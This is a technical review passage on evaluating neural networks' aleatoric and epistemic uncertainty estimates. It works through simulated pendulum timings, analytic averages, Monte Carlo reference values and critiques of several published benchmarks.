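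For some combinations of function and noise, a formula gives the exact mean without any runs. Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, use this in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards. Their program predicts a normal distribution for the next state of its environment and needs the average value of that state. They build the value function from bell-shaped bumps. A bump of height 1 and width b, centred on c, has the average

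b/√(b² + s²) × exp(−(μ − c)²/(2(b² + s²)))

over a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s.

A narrow bump is hard to average by simulation because most draws miss it. With a bump of width b = 0.1 at the centre and input noise of standard deviation s = 1, the exact average is 0.0995, and a simulation needs about 61,000 draws to get within 1%. Sharma and Precup give an example with two actions worth 0.057 and 0.025 on average, where a program that uses only a few draws often picks the worse one.

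Such formulas work only for certain functions. With normal noise, these include bumps and polynomials but not the pendulum formula. One could fit a sum of bumps to the pendulum formula over the range of likely periods. The calculation would then be exact for the fitted curve, but any gap between that curve and the pendulum formula would remain as an error.

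## Neural-network estimates compared with the reference

To check a network's aleatoric estimate, we need cases where we know the correct value. Most data sets don't provide it, because they record one outcome per case and a single outcome has no spread. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, explains that getting a reference value requires a special set-up, such as measuring the same quantity several times or asking many people to label the same image. Another option is to simulate data with a known function and known noise.

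### The same uncertainty for every pendulum

For each simulated pendulum, Caldeira and Nord drew a timing noise level at random from a fixed range, then drew the ten timings with that noise. They compared a deep ensemble, dropout with learned dropout rates, and a Bayesian network trained with Flipout.

The reference came from linear propagation of the observed spread of the ten timings. The table shows the correlation between each method's aleatoric estimate and this reference, averaged over six runs.

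| Timing noise in the training data | Deep ensemble | Dropout | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 1–10% | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
| 1–20% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

With noise of 1–5%, all three methods gave every pendulum the same relative uncertainty, roughly the average in the training data. Caldeira and Nord explain that a model often starts by predicting the training average for every case, and may never learn to tell cases apart if they vary too little.

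Estimating a separate uncertainty for each pendulum could lower the loss only slightly. If a forecaster averages ten timings with noise of ν percent, the relative variance of g is 2² + (2ν)²/10 in squared percentage points. The ruler always contributes 2%, so the uncertainty ranges only from 2.1% with the best stopwatch to 3.7% with the worst. Using the correct relative uncertainty for each pendulum instead of a single value for all of them lowers the average loss by 0.03. The reduction is 0.11 for noise of 1–10% and 0.22 for noise of 1–20%. These figures assume that the network can determine the noise level exactly, but ten timings give it only to within about 24%.

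Caldeira and Nord warn that a calibration plot, which shows what share of outcomes fell inside intervals of each nominal size, may not reveal this failure. Suppose a network reports an uncertainty of 2.85% for every pendulum in the 1–5% range. Its one-standard-deviation intervals then contain the true value 70% of the time, close to the nominal 68%. But they contain it 83% of the time for the pendulums with the best stopwatches and 55% of the time for those with the worst.

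Checking the intervals within groups of cases reveals the problem. *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) applied eight methods to signals from optical pulse sensors, the kind found in smartwatches, to predict blood pressure and detect an irregular heartbeat. Checks within groups of cases showed behaviour that scores for the whole test set did not, and the best method depended on the task and the score. The study had no reference values, but these checks don't need any.

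Caldeira and Nord recommend checking whether the estimates vary from case to case and, if they don't, adding noisier training cases, artificially if necessary. This works for their pendulums because the ten timings show how noisy each case is. With a single timing, a network couldn't distinguish the artificially noisy cases from the original ones, so it would overestimate the uncertainty for the original ones.

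Even when the estimates followed the reference, they were too high where it was low and too low where it was high. Caldeira and Nord think the cause is an uneven spread of uncertainties in the training data, but the reference is probably also part of the cause. Ten timings can scatter by 25% by chance even though no stopwatch had noise above 20%. A good network would estimate a lower noise level, while the reference is calculated directly from the 25%.

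Linear propagation also describes how the formula's results scatter around the true g, whereas the networks learned to predict g from the readings. For noise of 1–20%, applying the formula to the average timing would give a mean squared error of about 0.65 (m/s²)². Also using the fact that g lies between 5 and 15 m/s² could reduce this to roughly 0.47, and the networks achieved 0.49 to 0.50. The variances from linear propagation were therefore, on average, more than a third too large for the networks' task.

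Caldeira and Nord had no reference for the epistemic part and only checked whether it rose outside the training range. For pendulums with g above 15 m/s², all three methods predicted values near 15 but never higher. The epistemic estimates of the ensemble and the Bayesian network rose, but much too slowly to cover the errors. The dropout network's estimate stayed near zero because its learned dropout rates had fallen below 0.0001, so hardly any units were switched off. Caldeira and Nord recommend ensembles overall.

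### Noise in numbers and in images

Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024), in *DeepUQ*, compared ensembles of ten networks with evidential regression on two simple tasks. In one, the network predicts y = mx from m and x, and in the other it predicts the total brightness of a simulated galaxy, the sum of its 32 × 32 pixel values. The true y is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2 in both tasks. They added noise to either the recorded y or the input, at three levels that correspond to an output standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, for a total of 12 experiments per method.

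Both functions are linear, so linear propagation has no curvature error. For input noise of s_u, it gives output noise of |m| × s_u for the line and √1024 × s_u = 32s_u for the sum of the pixels.

Both methods' estimates rose with the noise. Nevin and colleagues counted a method as matching the reference if the reference lay within one standard deviation of the method's estimates across the test cases. The ensembles matched in seven of 12 experiments and evidential regression in two. Evidential regression's estimates were mostly too high at the lowest noise level and too low at the other two. Both methods did worst on images with noisy pixels, especially at the highest noise level.

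This criterion favours methods with erratic estimates. Suppose the true value is 0.100. One method's estimates average 0.096 with a standard deviation of 0.001, and another's average 0.080 with a standard deviation of 0.030. The first method fails and the second passes, although the first has a typical error of 0.004 and the second 0.036. The noise in these experiments was the same for every case, so any variation in the estimates was an error. The counts of seven and two alone therefore don't show which method was more accurate.

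The networks' squared errors on new cases also provide a check on the reference. No predictor can have an expected squared error below the true aleatoric variance, so these errors set an upper limit for that variance. The table shows them for the highest noise level, where the reference variance is 0.1² = 0.01.

| Experiment | Squared error, ensemble | Squared error, evidential regression |
|---|---|---|
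| Line, noise in y | 0.0098 | 0.0097 |
| Line, noise in x | 0.0091 | 0.0092 |
| Images, noise in y | 0.0099 | 0.0086 |
| Images, noise in the pixels | 0.0047 | 0.0042 |

With noise in the recorded y, the errors are close to 0.01, as expected. With noise in x, a forecaster can use the fact that the true y lies between 0 and 2. For instance, a reading that implies y = 2.1 must be too high. Using this range lowers the expected squared error to 0.0091, almost exactly what the networks achieved.

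For the noisy pixels, the errors are less than half the reference variance. Nevin and colleagues measured them on 500 images, which gives a sampling error of about 6%, too small to explain the gap. The errors are probably lower because a network doesn't have to add up all the pixels and can ignore those far from the galaxy, which contain noise but almost no light. The noise in about 480 of the 1,024 pixels would produce an error of 0.0047.

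The correct standard deviation in this experiment is therefore at most about 0.07, not 0.1. A method that always reported 0.07 would have failed the test. Evidential regression reported values below 0.1, and part of that shortfall was correct.

### What a Monte Carlo reference has to sample

For strongly curved functions with a lot of noise, the reference must come from a Monte Carlo simulation, and the result depends on what the simulation samples. In one example, a string is measured as exactly half a metre long, and a stopwatch with a jitter of 0.284 s (20% of the reading) gives a single timing of 1.42 s. As before, g is spread evenly between 5 and 15 m/s².

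A simulation can draw a million values of g from this range, calculate each period, add stopwatch noise and keep only the cases whose reading falls within 0.01 s of 1.42 s. About 21,000 cases remain, and the standard deviation of their g values is the appropriate reference for the network's task.

| Method | Spread of g |
|---|---|
| Linear propagation from the reading | 3.9 m/s² |
| Noise drawn around the reading and put through the formula | About 6.9 m/s², sometimes far more |
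| True g among pendulums with this reading | 2.5 m/s² |

Without any reading, the standard deviation of g is 2.9 m/s². The first two methods give larger values, so neither can describe the uncertainty of someone who knows both the reading and the range. A network that correctly gave 2.5 m/s² would look badly overconfident compared with either method.

Several studies use Monte Carlo simulation in their checks but do not sample the true inputs that could have produced a reading. When Angrisani and colleagues tested their circuit network, they sampled noise around the readings, and the network did not output a variance to compare with the result.

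*Use of synthetic data for training dose estimation neural networks in CT* (2026) trains networks to predict the radiation dose a patient receives from a CT scan. The training doses come from Monte Carlo simulations, whose finite number of runs leaves an uncertainty of 5.5%. This is noise in the recorded outcomes, so it belongs in the aleatoric estimate of a network trained on them. But the researchers set 5.5% as the minimum for the estimates of all five networks, so that value can't show whether the networks would have learned the noise level without the minimum.

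Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Monte Carlo Quantile Regression for Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty*, reconstruct the temperature across a heated plate from a limited number of sensors. They added known noise to the sensor readings, either normal with a standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.5, or uniform up to ±0.3 or ±1. Their network takes a number between 0 and 1 as an extra input and returns the corresponding quantile of the temperature, so 0.5 gives the median. The Monte Carlo step runs the network with many random values of this number and takes the standard deviation of the outputs. Because every draw goes through the trained network, this standard deviation is the network's own estimate and can't serve as an independent reference.

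### Networks that receive the noise level

If we know the size of the noise in each reading, we could give it to the network as another input. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, built networks with one input for the mean of each measurement and another for its standard deviation. They tested an ordinary network, an ensemble and four other methods, including dropout and Flipout. One task was to tell apart two classes of points that form interlocking half-circles.

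They trained the networks with a standard deviation of 0.2 and then raised it to as much as 2. The confidence of the ensemble and of Flipout fell clearly, while that of the other methods hardly changed. On small images of clothing, they trained with 0.1 and tested up to 0.3, and the pattern was the same. When the training data covered several noise levels, most methods learned to ignore the second input. (The paper's text names Flipout as the exception, but a figure caption names ensembles.)

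Ignoring the second input was correct in Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich's set-up, although they regard it as a failure. The "mean" was the clean original and the second input consisted of random numbers drawn with the stated standard deviation, so the class of a point was equally easy to determine whether that standard deviation was 0 or 2. The ensemble's confidence probably fell because the second inputs were unlike any in its training data, which would make the added uncertainty epistemic.

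A fair test would give the network a noisy reading together with its true noise level. In the earlier example with normal true inputs (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and f(x) = x, the correct prediction for a reading of 2 is 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.45 if s_u = 0.5, and 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.71 if s_u = 1. A network that uses the noise level correctly should therefore change both its prediction and its uncertainty when the noise level changes.

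Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, added real noise to the inputs. Their Bayesian network predicts the oil temperature inside an electrical transformer at a floating solar plant in Spain. This temperature determines how fast the transformer's insulation ages. The network is physics-informed, meaning its training rewards outputs that both fit the measurements and satisfy a known equation, here the heat diffusion equation.

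Ramirez and colleagues added normal noise to the temperature and load readings, with a standard deviation of 2%, 4% or 6% of each signal's maximum. The aleatoric estimate rose at each step, while the epistemic estimate stayed about the same. Both results are expected, but without a reference they don't show whether the aleatoric estimate is the right size, since an estimate twice as large would also have risen. The researchers also had a conventional numerical solver for the same equation, and running it on many noisy copies of the readings would have given at least an approximate reference.

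*Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) adds a second model that estimates the uncertainty of an already trained network from that network's input and output. The researchers corrupted the inputs with noise at seven standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the estimates rose with the noise. They compared the estimates with the network's actual errors, which include the aleatoric part but also any error that arises because the network isn't suited to such noisy inputs. A simulated reference would also have to clip the noisy inputs to between 0 and 1, as the experiment did. At the highest noise level, clipping changes about a third of the values that started at 0.5.

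### The model's own errors counted as noise

A variance output learns the size of the network's errors, whatever causes them. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, tested how much of a model's own error ends up in its aleatoric estimate. They used a curve that is hard to learn where the noise is low:

y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise with standard deviation x²

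where x lies between 0 and 1. The curve goes through about seven full waves between x = 0 and x = 0.2 and is nearly flat near x = 1. Only about 7% of the cases have x below 0.2, which is about 36 out of 500. A network that misses the waves and predicts zero there has a typical error of 0.7, while the true noise is at most 0.04.

Jiménez and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on 50, 100 and 500 cases. Like the others, the deep ensemble greatly overestimated the noise on the left side, and more data did not correct this. Its epistemic estimate shrank with more data even though its curve was still wrong. They conclude that a low epistemic estimate is no reason to trust the aleatoric one.

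The reference for the epistemic part comes from training ten networks with different random starts on each of 20 fresh training sets. This is also a Monte Carlo simulation, but it draws training sets and random starts instead of noisy inputs, so its spread measures how much the fitted curve depends on both. The disagreement within a deep ensemble measures only the dependence on random starts.

| Quantity | 100 training cases | 500 training cases |
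|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty, reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Epistemic uncertainty, deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Average distance of the ensemble's mean from the true curve | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Average error of the ensemble's noise estimate | 0.235 | 0.122 |

Even the reference misses a bias that all 200 networks share. Jiménez and colleagues could measure that bias only because they knew the true curve. Their largest training set had 500 cases. A network trained on many thousands would probably learn the waves, and its noise estimate should then improve. But a user with real data can't tell from the two estimates whether the network has learned them.

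The experiments of Nevin and colleagues show a similar error. For images with the lowest noise in y, the reference variance was 0.0001, but the ensemble's squared error was 0.0006. A variance output that matched this error would give a standard deviation of 0.024, more than twice the true 0.01.

The comparison is clearest when the true noise is zero. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) train networks to replace slow engineering simulations of air flow around cars and aircraft wings, and of car crashes. The same design always gives the same simulated result, so there is no aleatoric uncertainty given the full input. One of their methods still learns a residual variance, because the network doesn't reproduce every detail of the simulation. They call this variance model discrepancy and report it separately from the epistemic variance.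 The name doesn't affect the intervals, but an engineer who mistook the variance for noise would wrongly conclude that a better model can't help.

*Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that a variance output measures only aleatoric uncertainty. Inputs far from the training data, whose uncertainty is epistemic, may also produce a high predicted variance. The paper argues this but doesn't measure it. Young's networks suggest that it doesn't always happen, because they became confident that the odds were even on a kind of case they were never trained on.

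An epistemic estimate can also be mistaken for noise. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) reports that the variance from dropout did not resemble the known noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.05, even when the researchers built that value into the loss. Dropout variance is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, so this mismatch alone is not a fault. The more serious finding is that the dropout variance was fairly uniform across the inputs, whereas the variance of a Gaussian process grew with distance from the data.

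### Whether the two estimates vary independently

If one estimate measures noise and the other measures ignorance, one should sometimes be high when the other is low. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* with 19 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on the smaller CIFAR-10. For the twelve methods that allow the entropy split, they calculated the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order.

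It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Results were similar with a second formula for splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, and on a data set with deliberately added epistemic uncertainty.

Some correlation between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is legitimate. If n training cases lie near an input and the outcome noise there has variance v, the fitted mean has a variance of about v/n, so for a given n, epistemic uncertainty rises with the noise. If the training cases were spread evenly, even perfect estimates of the two would rank all inputs in the same order. In ImageNet, ambiguous images are also rarer than clear ones, so n is smaller for them and their epistemic uncertainty is even higher.

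Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, based on comparing the networks' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among people who labelled the same images. Human disagreement is a noisy measure of the true ambiguity, and noise lowers correlations, so the real limit could be higher.

The human labels also served as a reference for the aleatoric estimates. Nearly all methods had a rank correlation with this reference between 0.37 and 0.46, and no method stood out. The reference doesn't quite fit the task, because the networks trained on the original ImageNet labels, which came from a different labelling process. Many images also have the same level of disagreement between labellers, so even a perfect method would score below 1.

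The exception was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Its correlation with human disagreement was close to zero, but it was the best at recognising corrupted images. Mucsányi and colleagues paired it with the uncertainty of an ordinary network and found a correlation of only 0.15 between the two. They see such pairs as a promising way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. But part of the method's success came from training on the type of corruption used in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one step stronger.

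The aleatoric estimate for the same data can depend heavily on the method. For the transformer, the Bayesian network of Ramirez and colleagues gave aleatoric values between about 0.1 and 1.4, while a dropout network gave values between 0.5 and 5.5. The dropout network's epistemic values were also about a hundred times larger. The two networks had the same inputs, so they can't both be right if aleatoric uncertainty is what remains when the model is fully known.

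The training settings also affected the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Ramirez and colleagues varied the number of points at which the Bayesian network had to satisfy the heat equation. With 5,000 points, the epistemic uncertainty was higher, which they attribute to too little physics in the training. With 20,000 points, the epistemic part shrank and the aleatoric part grew, although the sensors were no noisier. Forecasts were best with 10,000 points. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* lists a requirement that the aleatoric estimate stay the same when a model is retrained on the same data with new random starting weights. This check doesn't need a reference, but a network that makes the same error every time will pass it.
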